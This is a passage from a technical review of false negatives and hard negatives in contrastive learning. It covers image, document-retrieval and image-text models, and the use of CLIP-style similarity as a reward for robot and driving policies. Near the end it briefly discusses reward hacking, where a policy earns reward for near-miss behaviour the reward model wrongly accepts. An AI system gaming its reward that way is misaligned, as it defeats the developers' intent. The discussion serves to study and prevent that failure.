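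Without labels, a training method has to detect false negatives before it can correct for them. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* flags the negatives most similar to several extra crops of the anchor image. This identifies false negatives with only about 40% accuracy. With a cruder detector that used the anchor alone, relabelling the flagged negatives as matches made the model worse than leaving them as negatives, but dropping them still helped.

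Chen, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning*, instead cluster the embeddings after every pass through the data and treat pictures in the same cluster as false negatives. Because the clusters improve as the model trains, they use only the most confident assignments at first and all of them by the end. Removing the suspected false negatives gave 69.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 67.5% for MoCo-v2. They also report that false negatives do more damage on datasets with more classes, which is surprising because a random negative then shares the anchor's class less often. However, their comparison model uses the labels to form extra matches as well as to remove false negatives, so part of the damage may come from the absence of those matches.

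Both detectors rely on similarity, which is reasonable for photographs because two similar pictures usually show the same kind of thing. But "open the middle drawer" is also similar to "open the upper drawer", so a similarity-based detector would discard the near misses that the loop is supposed to add. Goal descriptions need a detector that can tell a paraphrase from a near miss.

The image results also transfer imperfectly because all four of these later studies measure the accuracy of a new classifier trained on frozen embeddings. Such a classifier can reweight the components of an embedding, whereas a reward computed from cosine similarity uses the embedding unchanged.

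### Relabelled documents

Document retrieval is closer to the problem of goal descriptions. A retriever embeds a query and a large collection of documents, then returns the documents most similar to the query. The query corresponds to the behaviour and the document to the description. Training sets pair each query with one or a few documents that a person has marked as relevant, plus hard negatives that a search system ranked highly. Some of those negatives also answer the query, because nobody has read the whole collection to find every relevant document.

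The usual measure is nDCG@10, which rewards a retriever for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{\mathrm{rel}_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $\mathrm{rel}_r$ is the relevance of the document at rank $r$, and $Z$ is the value of the sum for the best possible order. On a scale of 0 to 100, a query with a single relevant document scores 100 if that document comes first, 63 if second, 29 if tenth and 0 if lower.

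Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models recheck the negatives in a standard collection of training data in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*. GPT-4o-mini saw each query with the document marked as relevant and up to 25 negatives, and flagged any false negatives, meaning negatives that also answered the query. GPT-4o, which is more reliable but more expensive, then checked the flagged cases. It confirmed at least one false negative for 67% of the queries in MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, but for only 3% in a set of scientific papers. Across all seven datasets, 52% of queries had at least one. Most of the affected queries had just one false negative, typically among about 20 other negatives.

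Thakur and colleagues then trained retrievers on three repaired versions of the data and tested them on 16 datasets from the BEIR benchmark, seven of which cover material absent from training.

| Treatment of confirmed false negatives | E5, all 16 | E5, 7 unseen | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Discard the query and all its documents | 50.6 | 42.3 | not tested | not tested |
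| Drop the false negatives | 51.1 | 43.1 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| Relabel them as matches | 51.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 45.4 |

Relabelling scores highest throughout the table, but it both stops the loss from pushing away good documents and gives the model extra matches to learn from. Dropping does only the first, and it gained 0.3 points for the small E5 model and lost 0.2 for the larger Qwen model. So most of relabelling's benefit seems to come from the extra matches. These results are weaker evidence that false negatives do harm than the 3.8 points that Hard Negative Mixing recovered by removing them.

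On 670 pairs that people also judged, GPT-4o's agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, the query asked which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is a food magazine, and GPT-4o wrongly accepted an article about a third, *Food & Wine*. This mistake is minor for a search engine, since the article is at least about food magazines, but it would matter a great deal for a reward model. The equivalent mistake with goal descriptions is to accept "open the middle drawer" for the upper-drawer video.

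The results may hint that such slips do harm. Climate-FEVER, where the task is to find evidence about specific climate claims, is the only one of the 16 datasets on which relabelling lowered the scores of both retrievers and of a reranker (a slower model that reads the query and the document together). Scores fell by 1.0 to 2.7 points. One dataset is limited evidence, but loose relabelling ought to hurt on a task that depends on exact claims.

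Before relabelling any data, Thakur and colleagues tried removing whole datasets from the original collection of 15. Removing ELI5 raised E5's average on 14 BEIR datasets from 51.9 to 52.5. Keeping only the seven most useful datasets raised it to 52.9, with less than half of the training pairs. They used BEIR scores to choose those seven, so this gain on BEIR is probably somewhat inflated. A dataset's usefulness also depends on more than how clean it is. MS MARCO had by far the most false negatives, yet removing its passage data lowered the average to 50.8.

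Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, repeated the exercise with open models and made the check more concrete. Their language model first has to copy out the words in each document that answer the query, or report that there are none. It then ranks the extracts. If a negative's extract ranks above that of the marked document, the negative becomes a match. If it ranks below, the negative leaves the training data, and only documents without an answer remain as negatives. With a retriever built on Mistral-7B, the BEIR average rose from 54.6 to 54.7 with dropping alone, 55.1 with relabelling alone and 55.4 with both. (They also tested E5, but their scores for relabelling alone are identical on all 16 datasets to scores that Thakur and colleagues report for dropping, so the Mistral comparison is safer.)

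Their most useful result for the proposed loop is that repair with a weak checker can be worse than no repair. E5's average was 50.8 without repair, 52.1 with Qwen3-32B as the labelling model, and 50.1 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The small model relabelled or removed 7 of every 10 hard negatives, against 3.8 for the large one, so it probably discarded a lot of useful training material and added bad matches. The two models' agreement with people differed only modestly (kappas of 0.31 and 0.37), and a developer could easily overlook that difference when choosing a checker.

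### Negatives written by a language model

All the negatives so far came from existing data or mixtures of it. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested negatives that a language model writes from scratch. Of these experiments, it is the closest to adversarial goal descriptions. Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small retriever, Qwen3-0.6B, on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. The table gives averages over the four datasets. Recall@10 is the percentage of relevant documents that rank in the top ten.

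| Negatives for each query | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random documents | 62.8 | 72.7 |
| 15 mined documents | 64.7 | 71.7 |
| Only written ones, simple prompt | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Only written ones, structured prompt | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| 15 mined and 3 written, simple prompt | 63.1 | 70.3 |
| 15 mined and 3 written, with both remedies | 66.6 | 74.1 |

Training on mined negatives instead of random ones raised nDCG@10 by about 2 points but lowered recall by a point. The mined negatives seem to have improved the order of the top results while making the retriever miss a few more of the relevant documents. Training on written negatives alone ruined the retriever. Adding three of them to fifteen mined ones helped a little on one dataset and hurt on the other three, by up to 3.6 points.

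Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to two failures. One is that a language model given a simple request for a hard negative often writes vague background text or drifts to another topic, instead of writing a document that almost answers the query. About 24% of the model-written negatives fell into embedding clusters that contained no other kind of text. The better negatives tended to get one specific thing wrong, such as the person or the date.

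The other failure is that a retriever can learn to recognise a language model's habits of phrasing and push away documents that have them, whether or not they answer the query. A machine-written negative had about 1.3 times the softmax weight of a mined one early in training, but only about 0.005 times by the end. If all the negatives are machine-written and all the matches are human-written, spotting machine-written text is enough to reach a low loss. That doesn't help with a test collection of 100,000 human-written documents, which would explain the near-zero scores. Zhang and colleagues call this a collapse, though they measured rankings there and not whether the embeddings had converged.

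They also argue that written negatives keep doing harm after the model has learned to spot them, because their gradients stay large but become less aligned with the retrieval task. This is hard to reconcile with InfoNCE, unless they measured the gradients without the softmax weight. A negative's gradient is proportional to that weight, which shrinks as the model learns to spot the negative. The harm may instead come early, while the written negatives still have as much weight as the mined ones.

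Their remedy, CausalNeg, has a part for each failure. To write the negatives, a language model first lists what a document must contain to answer the query, then writes documents that each violate one of these requirements. It can swap an entity, shift to a neighbouring question or break a condition such as a date. It also receives real documents from the collection and imitates their style. With this procedure, the share of written negatives in clusters of their own fell from 24% to 3%.

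For the stylistic shortcut, they add a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}}+\lambda\,(-H+B)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the softmax probabilities among the written negatives. $B$ is the squared difference between their total probability and their share of all negatives, which is 3 in 18. The weight $\lambda$ scales the added term. Zhang and colleagues intend the entropy term to keep the written negatives from clustering at one level of similarity that would give them away. The model could satisfy the entropy term by pushing all the written negatives equally far away, which $B$ penalises.

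On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, training with mined negatives alone scored 56.8, and adding three simply prompted negatives reduced this to 53.2. Better writing without the extra loss term gave 57.6, and the extra term without better writing gave 57.1. Using both gave 59.0, and raising the number of written negatives from three to ten gave 60.7. Either change alone therefore reversed the drop, but a clear gain required both. These results come from one small retriever, so the size of the effect in other models is uncertain.

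CausalNeg's negatives were also less similar to their queries than the simply prompted ones, with an average cosine of 0.52 against 0.63. This suggests a problem with step 2 of the proposed loop, which keeps the descriptions that the reward model scores highest. A filter like that would, on average, have selected the simply prompted negatives, which were the worse set. A description can score high because it is a near miss or because its text is general and plausible enough to suit almost anything.

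The stylistic shortcut would carry over to goal descriptions. If people label the robot videos with short commands and the generator writes "the robot arm carefully opens the middle drawer", a reward model could reject the sentence for its wording without learning which drawer moved. Having the generator rewrite the true descriptions too would remove this clue, though Zhang and colleagues did not try the equivalent with documents. They also had no separate checker. They assume that a document written to fail a query does fail it, which step 3 is meant to test.

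### What each remedy assumes

These experiments offer four ways to handle false negatives. The gains in the table are in percentage points of accuracy for images and points of nDCG@10 for documents, so the image and document gains are not comparable.

| Remedy | Assumption | Measured effect | Likely failure in a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the suspects | Losing some true negatives costs little | Images +1.0; E5 +0.3; Qwen2.5-7B −0.2 | Near misses disappear from training |
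| Relabel them as matches | The detector hardly ever accepts a near miss | Images +1.8; E5 +0.7; Qwen2.5-7B +1.4 | False positive rewards |
| Down-weight negatives by formula | The developer knows how common false negatives are and can imitate them | Images +0.3 | Paraphrases and near misses get the same treatment |
| Filter by a stronger model's score | False negatives outscore true ones | E5 +0.3 | The most deceptive descriptions go first |

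The figure for down-weighting comes from Robinson and colleagues' experiments on tinyImageNet, where the correction alone raised accuracy from 53.4% to 53.7%, and adding hard weighting raised it to 57.0%. The figure for filtering comes from Choi and colleagues, who tested discarding any negative that a reranker scores above 95% of the marked document's score.

That filter needs a scoring model that doesn't share the retriever's mistakes, and Thakur and colleagues give a reason to doubt that existing rerankers meet this requirement. They tested how well six of them could identify the false negatives that GPT-4o had confirmed. On two of the four datasets, even the best reranker found only 53% and 64% of them. They suspect that the rerankers' training data contained the same false negatives.

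Dropping is the safer default for a reward model, even though relabelling has the best record in retrieval. A developer who wants the extra matches could relabel only the paraphrases that a simulator or a person has confirmed.

### From ranking documents to rewarding a policy

A reward can have a good nDCG score and still mislead a policy. nDCG compares documents for one query at a time, and the query corresponds to the behaviour, so adding the bonus $c(b)$ changes neither nDCG nor the loss over descriptions.

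Averages also hide the kind of rare error that training a policy can make common. If 98 videos out of 100 rank the right description first and the other two rank it second, nDCG@10 is 99.3. One of those two could be the upper-drawer video, with "open the middle drawer" ranked first. That error lowers the score by only about a third of a point.

These experiments don't search for such errors. The test queries and documents stay fixed regardless of what the retriever learns, and even CausalNeg writes its negatives once, before training, without using the retriever's scores. A closer analogue would fix one document, let an adversary rewrite the query to raise the document's score, and count how often the highest-scoring query is one that the document doesn't answer.

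## Image-text models trained on rewritten captions

Caption experiments are closer to the proposed loop than document retrieval is, because they keep the image fixed and change a word or two of the caption. A false caption made this way mismatches its photograph in the same way that "open the middle drawer" mismatches the upper-drawer video. Papers in this field call any such caption a hard negative, even if the model scores it low, so "false rewrite" is a less ambiguous name here.

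### Why CLIP ignores word order

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi et al., 2022) introduces ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 tests of whether a model is sensitive to word order. In one, the model is given a picture of a horse grazing and must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP, another image-text model, gave the second a probability of 81%. CLIP was right on 56% of spatial relations and 61% of verbs, where guessing gives 50%.

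Contrastive training does little to teach a model word order, because the model only has to pick the right caption from a batch and can usually do so from the objects the caption mentions. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two retrieval datasets, most models matched images and captions almost as well as before.

NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on batches that contain similar-looking images and, for each caption, a copy with its words rearranged. Like generated goal descriptions, the rearranged captions enter only the half of the loss that compares captions for a given image. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later reported average scores on the ARO benchmark of 82.1% for NegCLIP and 57.4% for CLIP.

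Much of that gain may have little to do with images. *BIVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that text-only models beat the best image-text models on ARO, because many of its false captions are nonsense, such as grass eating a horse. The usual benchmark is now SugarCrepe, whose false captions come from a language model and read fluently. On SugarCrepe, NegCLIP scored 85.6% and CLIP 76.6%. But a CLIP model fine-tuned on ordinary captions from COCO, the photo collection used to train NegCLIP, scored 84.7%, so the false rewrites seem to have added about one point.

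### Brown, blue and chestnut grass

A model that penalises every changed word would do well on all these tests, since every changed caption in them is false. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) adds captions that change the wording but stay true, called hard positives. Its test set has 56,191 images, each with its original caption, a false rewrite from an existing benchmark and a new hard positive. About half the cases replace one word or phrase, so "cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board far from pan" (false) and "cutting board near pan" (true). The rest swap two phrases, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door" (false) and "the open door and the crouched cat" (true).

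One of their photographs shows brown grass. The middle column of scores comes from DAC, a published method that trains on false rewrites. The last column comes from a model that Kamath and colleagues trained on both false rewrites and hard positives.

| Caption | CLIP | DAC | With hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "Blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
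| "Chestnut grass" (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP prefers blue grass to brown. DAC corrects that mistake, but then ranks chestnut grass below blue.

Across the whole test set, the usual measure is how often the original caption outscores the false rewrite. A stricter one requires the hard positive to outscore it too. Guessing gives 50% on the first and 33% on the second. These are the results, in percent, for captions with a replaced word or phrase:

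| Model | Original beats false rewrite | Original and hard positive both do | Only one of them does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Kamath and colleagues, false rewrites only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Kamath and colleagues, with hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |

DAC-LLM, the version of DAC that uses captions from a language model, beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual measure and by 2 on the stricter one. Five of the seven published methods that Kamath and colleagues tested still beat CLIP on the stricter measure, so the training helped those five, though much less than it appears to on the usual measure. Kamath and colleagues treat the drop between the two measures as damage from training on false rewrites, which goes too far for some of the models, because a guesser also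 scores 17 points lower on the stricter measure. The harm is clear for SVLC and DAC-LLM, which treat the original and its paraphrase differently in about 40% of cases, compared with 23% for CLIP.

Kamath and colleagues' explanation is that a model can reach a low loss by detecting that someone has altered a caption. The training data contains no altered captions that are true, so the model doesn't have to learn which changes make a caption false. The average scores fit this account. DAC-LLM's averages are 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for false rewrites and 0.131 for hard positives, while CLIP's are 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229.

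A reward model with this problem would miss successes whenever someone reworded a goal. If a developer counted attempts scoring above 0.145 as successes, then with DAC-LLM's averages the original wording would pass and the paraphrase would fail. For example, if the training videos are labeled "open the middle drawer" and a user asks the robot to "pull out the middle drawer", the robot could do so and receive no reward.

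Without a threshold, the harm depends on which videos lose score. If a rewording lowers every video's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the policy learns what it would have learned anyway. But the reward no longer favors success if the successful videos lose more. Kamath and colleagues scored paraphrases only against matching images, so their data can't show which of these happens.

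### Adding true paraphrases

The training data for the model with hard positives paired each of 591,753 COCO captions with one false rewrite and one rewording by the language model Llama 2 that kept the caption's meaning. Compared with training on false rewrites alone, adding the rewordings raised the stricter measure from 55.7% to 58.0% on replacements and from 60.5% to 61.1% on swaps, but lowered the usual measure by 5 points on replacements and 1 on swaps. Human annotators score 97% or better on all of these, so adding the rewordings closes only a small part of the gap.

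The paraphrases have to be close. A variant of SVLC also trained on looser rewordings scored about the same on replacements (45.0% against 44.5% on the stricter measure) and much worse on swaps (45.4% against 61.6%). Kamath and colleagues say the looser rewordings made the model more oversensitive, but their figures are mixed. The share of cases where only one true caption wins fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements and rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps.

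Training a model to tolerate one kind of rewording also doesn't make it tolerate another. A model trained only on swapped phrases, both true and false, scored 51.6% on replacements, while the model trained on both kinds of false rewrite and no hard positives scored 55.7%. A developer would therefore need paraphrases of every kind that users are likely to produce. The true descriptions that the loop's checker finds could supply some of these if the checker is strict.

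### Captions that give themselves away

A model can also reject generated captions by their style, even when they are grammatical, much as the retriever learned to spot machine-written documents. In *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT write false versions of COCO captions, and it often changed giraffes to elephants and airplanes to boats. Giraffes then appeared mostly in true captions and elephants in false ones, so a model could give any caption about elephants a low score without using the image. A text classifier given no images could tell true captions from false ones 75.9% of the time.

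Their filter uses such a classifier to clean the data:

1. Divide the captions into five parts.
2. Train the classifier on four parts and run it on the fifth.
3. Among the captions it labels correctly, delete the 30% it is most confident about, for true and false captions alike.
4. Repeat until each part has had its turn.

A new classifier trained on what remained was right only 56.4% of the time. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers yes or no when asked whether a caption matches an image. On MagicBrush, a set of photographs before and after editing, it scored 82.6 before fine-tuning, 83.0 after training on the unfiltered captions and 87.3 after training on the filtered ones. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 83.1, so the gain came from the choice of captions to remove. Filtering out more than about 40% made results worse because too little data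 remained.

In a contrastive reward model, such a clue would raise or lower a description's score regardless of what the video shows. This can't mislead a policy with one fixed instruction, but the model can reduce its loss without using the video, so it has less pressure to learn which drawer moved. A loop that rewrites its descriptions every round would also have to filter them every round, because the patterns in the generator's output may change.

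The benchmarks have the same weakness. SugarCrepe's captions were screened for grammar and common sense, yet a text-only classifier like Li and colleagues' reached 69.0%. Miranda and colleagues trained one detector to recognise generated images and another to recognise generated captions, then used them to choose whichever caption looked as natural as the photograph. This scored 74.6% on SugarCrepe, only 2 points less than CLIP gets by comparing the photograph with the captions. High SugarCrepe scores from models trained on generated captions are therefore hard to take at face value.

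### Changing the image instead of the caption

The tests so far have models rank captions for a single image, whereas a policy's reward has to rank videos for a single sentence. BiVLC, a benchmark by Miranda and colleagues, tests models in both directions, matching captions to images and images to captions. They used an image generator to draw each of SugarCrepe's false captions, then paid people to choose the best drawing and discard unclear cases. This left 2,933 sets, each with two captions and two images. The group score counts a set as correct only if the model picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption.

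The image-choice column is closest to a policy's situation, because the model sees the original caption and must choose the original photograph over a picture that matches the false rewrite.

| Fine-tuning of CLIP | SugarCrepe | Choosing the image for the original caption | BiVLC group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 69.2 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary COCO captions | 84.7 | 72.8 | 61.0 |
| NegCLIP | 85.6 | 70.1 | 58.8 |
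| False captions from a language model | 93.4 | 71.1 | 57.5 |
| False captions with images drawn from them | 89.4 | 81.5 | 69.3 |

Training on about 3.7 million false captions from the language model raised the SugarCrepe score by 17 points but the image-choice score by only 2. Ordinary captions raised the image-choice score by almost 4. One would expect this if a loss over descriptions does not constrain the comparison between behaviours. Adding images raised the image-choice score by 12 points, with fewer than 300,000 sets of captions and images. Miranda and colleagues estimate that 61% of these sets were faulty or ambiguous.

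The results may also reflect the bonus $c(b)$. Before fine-tuning, CLIP chose the right image for 82.8% of the false captions but only 69.2% of the originals, so it was biased towards the generated images. A bonus for generated images under every caption would produce this pattern, but so would generated images that partly fit the original caption, some of which the annotators may have missed. Training on the language model's false captions widened the gap from 14 points to 20, while training with images narrowed it to 9.

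Part of the gain from images may come from another shortcut, in which the model learns to pair natural captions with natural photographs. The detector distinguished generated images from real ones without error, and the training and test images came from the same generator. But this shortcut can't explain the whole gain, because the detectors alone reached a group score of 26.4 at best.

### CLIC and DeGLA

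SugarCrepe++ extends SugarCrepe with a second true caption in different words, and a model must rank both true captions above the false one. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) found that several earlier methods did worse than CLIP on SugarCrepe++. When the false caption was made by replacing words, DAC-LLM scored 89.4% on SugarCrepe, against 80.0% for CLIP, but 53.7% on SugarCrepe++, against 69.5% for CLIP.

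Their own method, CLIC, places two unrelated photographs side by side and joins a sentence about each into one caption. Swapping a word in one sentence with a word in the other, usually a noun for a noun or a verb for a verb, makes the caption false unless the two words mean the same thing. The swap needs no language model and leaves few stylistic clues to which caption is false, since the false caption has the same words as a true one. Each double picture also has four true captions, one of which has the two sentences in reverse order. An extra loss term pulls the embedding of that caption towards the embedding of the caption in the original order. CLIC trains only the text network, and every second training step is ordinary CLIP training on single images.

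On SugarCrepe++, the version of CLIC trained on Reddit images raised CLIP's accuracy from 69.5% to 76.0% on replaced words and from 45.7% to 61.5% on swapped ones. ImageNet classification accuracy fell by one point, to 62.3%, and retrieval improved in both directions. Peleg and colleagues also added the components one at a time. The false caption alone improved accuracy on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++, where accuracy improved only with the extra true captions and the term for reversed sentences. This supports the case for hard positives with a different method and different data. But in a test of the text network alone, the Reddit-trained version did slightly worse than CLIP at placing the two true captions closer to each other than to the false one.

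False captions can make an image-text model worse at matching captions to images even when only its text network is trained. Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) trained BLIP this way in *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*. Adding one generated false caption per image reduced how often the model ranked the right caption first from 54.5% to 50.8% on Flickr30k, and from 36.3% to 32.3% on COCO. Choosing an image for a caption got worse by only 0.4 points. A second model checks the long descriptions in their pipeline but not the false captions, so captions wrongly labelled false may account for some of the loss.

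DeGLA, by Hu and colleagues, is meant to preserve what CLIP has already learned. A language model writes about two million false captions. During training, a penalty discourages embeddings from drifting away from those of a slowly updated copy of the network. There are two further loss terms. One compares an image, and the other a caption, with only the matching caption and its false rewrites, so that easy negatives don't dilute the comparison.

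DeGLA averaged 86.1% on ARO, 4 points above NegCLIP. On 11 image classification datasets it wasn't trained on, its average accuracy was 58.7%, down from CLIP's 61.0%. The paper's headline gain of 13 points in classification is over CE-CLIP, an earlier method that had fallen to 45.7%, and the gain over NegCLIP is 0.6 points. The penalty looks worthwhile, because it recovered 1.8 points of classification accuracy and lowered ARO accuracy by only 0.1. A robot's reward model might benefit from a similar penalty, since it still has to recognise objects that don't appear in the false descriptions. It is unclear whether DeGLA accepts paraphrases, because none of its three caption benchmarks requires a model to rank a second true caption above the false one.

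### Half-truths and training without false captions

Near misses can also be made by adding words, rather than replacing or swapping them. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, appended one false detail to a short true description. CLIP scored the true description higher in only 34.0% of cases, well below the 50% expected from guessing. DeGLA reached 46.2% and NegCLIP 53.8%, the reverse of their order on ARO, so training against one kind of false caption is a poor guide to performance on another.

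For a robot, the appended detail could be a step it has not carried out. A video that shows only the drawer opening might score higher for "open the drawer and put the cup inside" than for "open the drawer". A generator that searches for high-scoring false descriptions should find many like this.

Kargi and colleagues raised the figure to 76.4% with CS-CLIP, which splits each caption into objects and relations and contrasts each one with a false version. When another language model wrote the false details, the score fell to 67.2%. NegCLIP's score fell by nearly as much, which suggests that the second set of false details was harder and that CS-CLIP had not just learned the patterns of one generator.

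False captions are still in common use, as in *Flow-CLIP* (2026), but they may not be necessary. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, with short phrases from the true captions, such as "a red couch", as additional matches. A model can usually match a long caption to its image from the objects alone. But many images contain both a couch and something red, so to match the short phrase the model has to learn which object is red. On SugarCrepe++, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.7% on replaced words and from 48.0% to 55.2% on swapped ones. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, although the paper's subtitle says there is no such loss.

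In the same comparison, CLIC improved on its own starting model by 15 points on swapped words, twice the gain of Pham and colleagues, so false captions may still be useful for that kind of error. Short true phrases avoid the generator and its stylistic clues but can still produce false negatives, because a general phrase such as "a red couch" or "open a drawer" is more likely than a full caption to be true of other items in the batch.

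## Comparing against a second description at scoring time

Retraining a model on false captions takes work and can damage what the model already does well. An easier defence keeps the model as it is and changes the formula that turns its scores into a reward. The agent then earns reward when its behaviour matches the goal description better than it matches another description. The comparison can also cancel a bonus that a behaviour gets under every description.

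Three studies have trained policies this way, each using a different formula. Below, $u$ is the embedding of the camera image and $v$ is the embedding of the goal description, both scaled to length 1.

### A neutral baseline

Rocamonde and colleagues add a description of the scene in its default state. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". If $w$ is the baseline's embedding and $P(u)$ is the point closest to $u$ on the line through $v$ and $w$, the reward is

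$$R_\alpha=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha P(u)+(1-\alpha)u-v\big\|^2$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary cosine similarity. At $\alpha=1$ only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal counts, and everything else in the picture drops out. Expanding the square gives a simpler form:

$$R_\alpha=(1-\alpha)^2R_0+\big(1-(1-\alpha)^2\big)R_1$$

$R_1$ depends on the image only through the gap $\mathrm{sim}(u,v)-\mathrm{sim}(u,w)$, so a bonus that raises both similarities equally doesn't change it. The reward therefore includes a fraction $(1-\alpha)^2$ of the bonus, which is a quarter at $\alpha=0.5$.

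Rocamonde and colleagues first tried this on two standard control problems. The baseline made little difference for balancing a pole on a cart. For driving a car up a mountain, the reward rose smoothly towards the summit only when they combined the baseline with more realistic textures. Policies trained with both succeeded every time at most values of $\alpha$, but no policy succeeded without the textures.

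The evidence from the humanoid is weaker. The success rates reported for its eight tasks come from runs without a baseline. In an offline test on kneeling, adding a baseline brought the reward closer to human labels of which images showed the robot kneeling, especially with smaller CLIP models. But when policies were trained with a baseline on the three tasks that had gone badly (hands on hips, arms crossed and standing on one leg), $\alpha=0.2$ did about as well as no baseline, and larger values did worse.

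The choice of baseline may be part of the reason. Every humanoid task used "a humanoid robot", so a robot standing with its arms at its sides is already much of the way from the baseline to "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed". A neutral baseline removes only what the goal shares with the empty scene, so a near miss is still rewarded for the other features it shares with the goal.

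### A set of competing goals

Baumli and colleagues compare the goal with other goals instead. They compute the softmax probability of the goal description among a set of descriptions and give a reward of 1 if it exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and 0 otherwise. If $v_j$ are the embeddings of the other goals, the agent gets the reward when

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)>\tau\log\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,v_j)/\tau}+\tau\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

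A shared bonus cancels completely here, and the last term is a safety margin. With one competing goal, a temperature of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, the true goal's score has to exceed the competing goal's by 0.022.

In the simulated house, the agents had to find an object, lift it, or put it next to another one. On the emulated phone, they had to open one of ten common apps, or one from a larger set with fifty less familiar apps. The image-text model stayed frozen, and the researchers tested the agents on goals held out from training. Larger models gave more accurate rewards on recorded behaviour and produced better agents. The wording "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because captions on the web describe what a picture shows.

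Baumli and colleagues report seeing no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that the true reward never dropped while the learned reward kept rising. This is a fairly weak test, because a policy that opened the wrong drawer in a third of its rewarded attempts would pass as long as it also opened the right drawer more often than before. They also report a systematic gap between the two rewards. Their experiments varied the model and the wording but not the set of competing goals, so they don't show how much the comparison contributed.

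### A description of what to avoid

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, pair a description of good driving with one of bad driving. The good one is "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the bad one is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". With embeddings $v^+$ and $v^-$, the score is

$$R=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}(u,v^+)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}(u,v^-)$$

Equal weights cancel a shared bonus exactly. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, the difference between them, 0.4 of the bonus, would remain.

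The researchers use this score to set a target speed. They rescale it to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the maximum speed, so the car should slow down when the scene looks like a collision. They reward the car for keeping to the target speed, and reduce the reward if it drifts from the centre of the lane, points the wrong way or weaves.

They trained in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, among 20 other vehicles, and tested on ten routes. The table gives averages over three training runs.

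| Reward | Routes completed successfully | Average speed (km/h) | Collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both descriptions | 93% | 19.3 | 0.02 |
| Good driving only | 75% | 19.4 | 1.47 |
| Bad driving only | 77% | 19.2 | 0.94 |
| Rocamonde and colleagues' formula | 0% | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Baumli and colleagues' formula | 0% | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The rewards in the last two rows lacked the terms for speed and lane position, so those rows overstate the advantage of the paired descriptions over the other formulas. An earlier method that used only a description of bad driving also had a success rate of 0%, which rose to 67% when Huang, Sheng and colleagues added a reward for speed. The first three rows are a fairer test of the descriptions, and in them the second description raises the success rate by 16 to 18 percentage points.

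Their recordings of individual accidents show one case where the method worked and one where it failed. When another car hit the agent's car from the side, the similarity to good driving hardly changed, but the similarity to bad driving peaked, so the combined score fell as it should. When the car left the road, the similarities to good and bad driving both fell, so the combined score stayed nearly flat. The researchers explain that their descriptions mention collisions but not leaving the road.

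Part of the explanation may be that both sentences mention a road. Two descriptions can share content that is relevant to the goal, and here the subtraction seems to have removed a useful warning that the good description provided by itself.

### Altered instructions and false rewards

None of these three studies checked systematically whether near misses still scored highly. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues made this check for plain cosine similarity. They fine-tuned CLIP on expert play from three game-like environments, then altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions. Some alterations changed the instruction, for example by adding "do not" or swapping two steps. Others reversed the recording or cut off its second half.

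The altered pairs still received high scores in all three environments. The paper plots these scores but doesn't count how often an altered pair was mistaken for a match, so there is no error rate to compare with the caption benchmarks. One alteration is also a questionable test, because it deletes the second of two steps from the instruction but keeps both in the recording, which still satisfies the shortened instruction.

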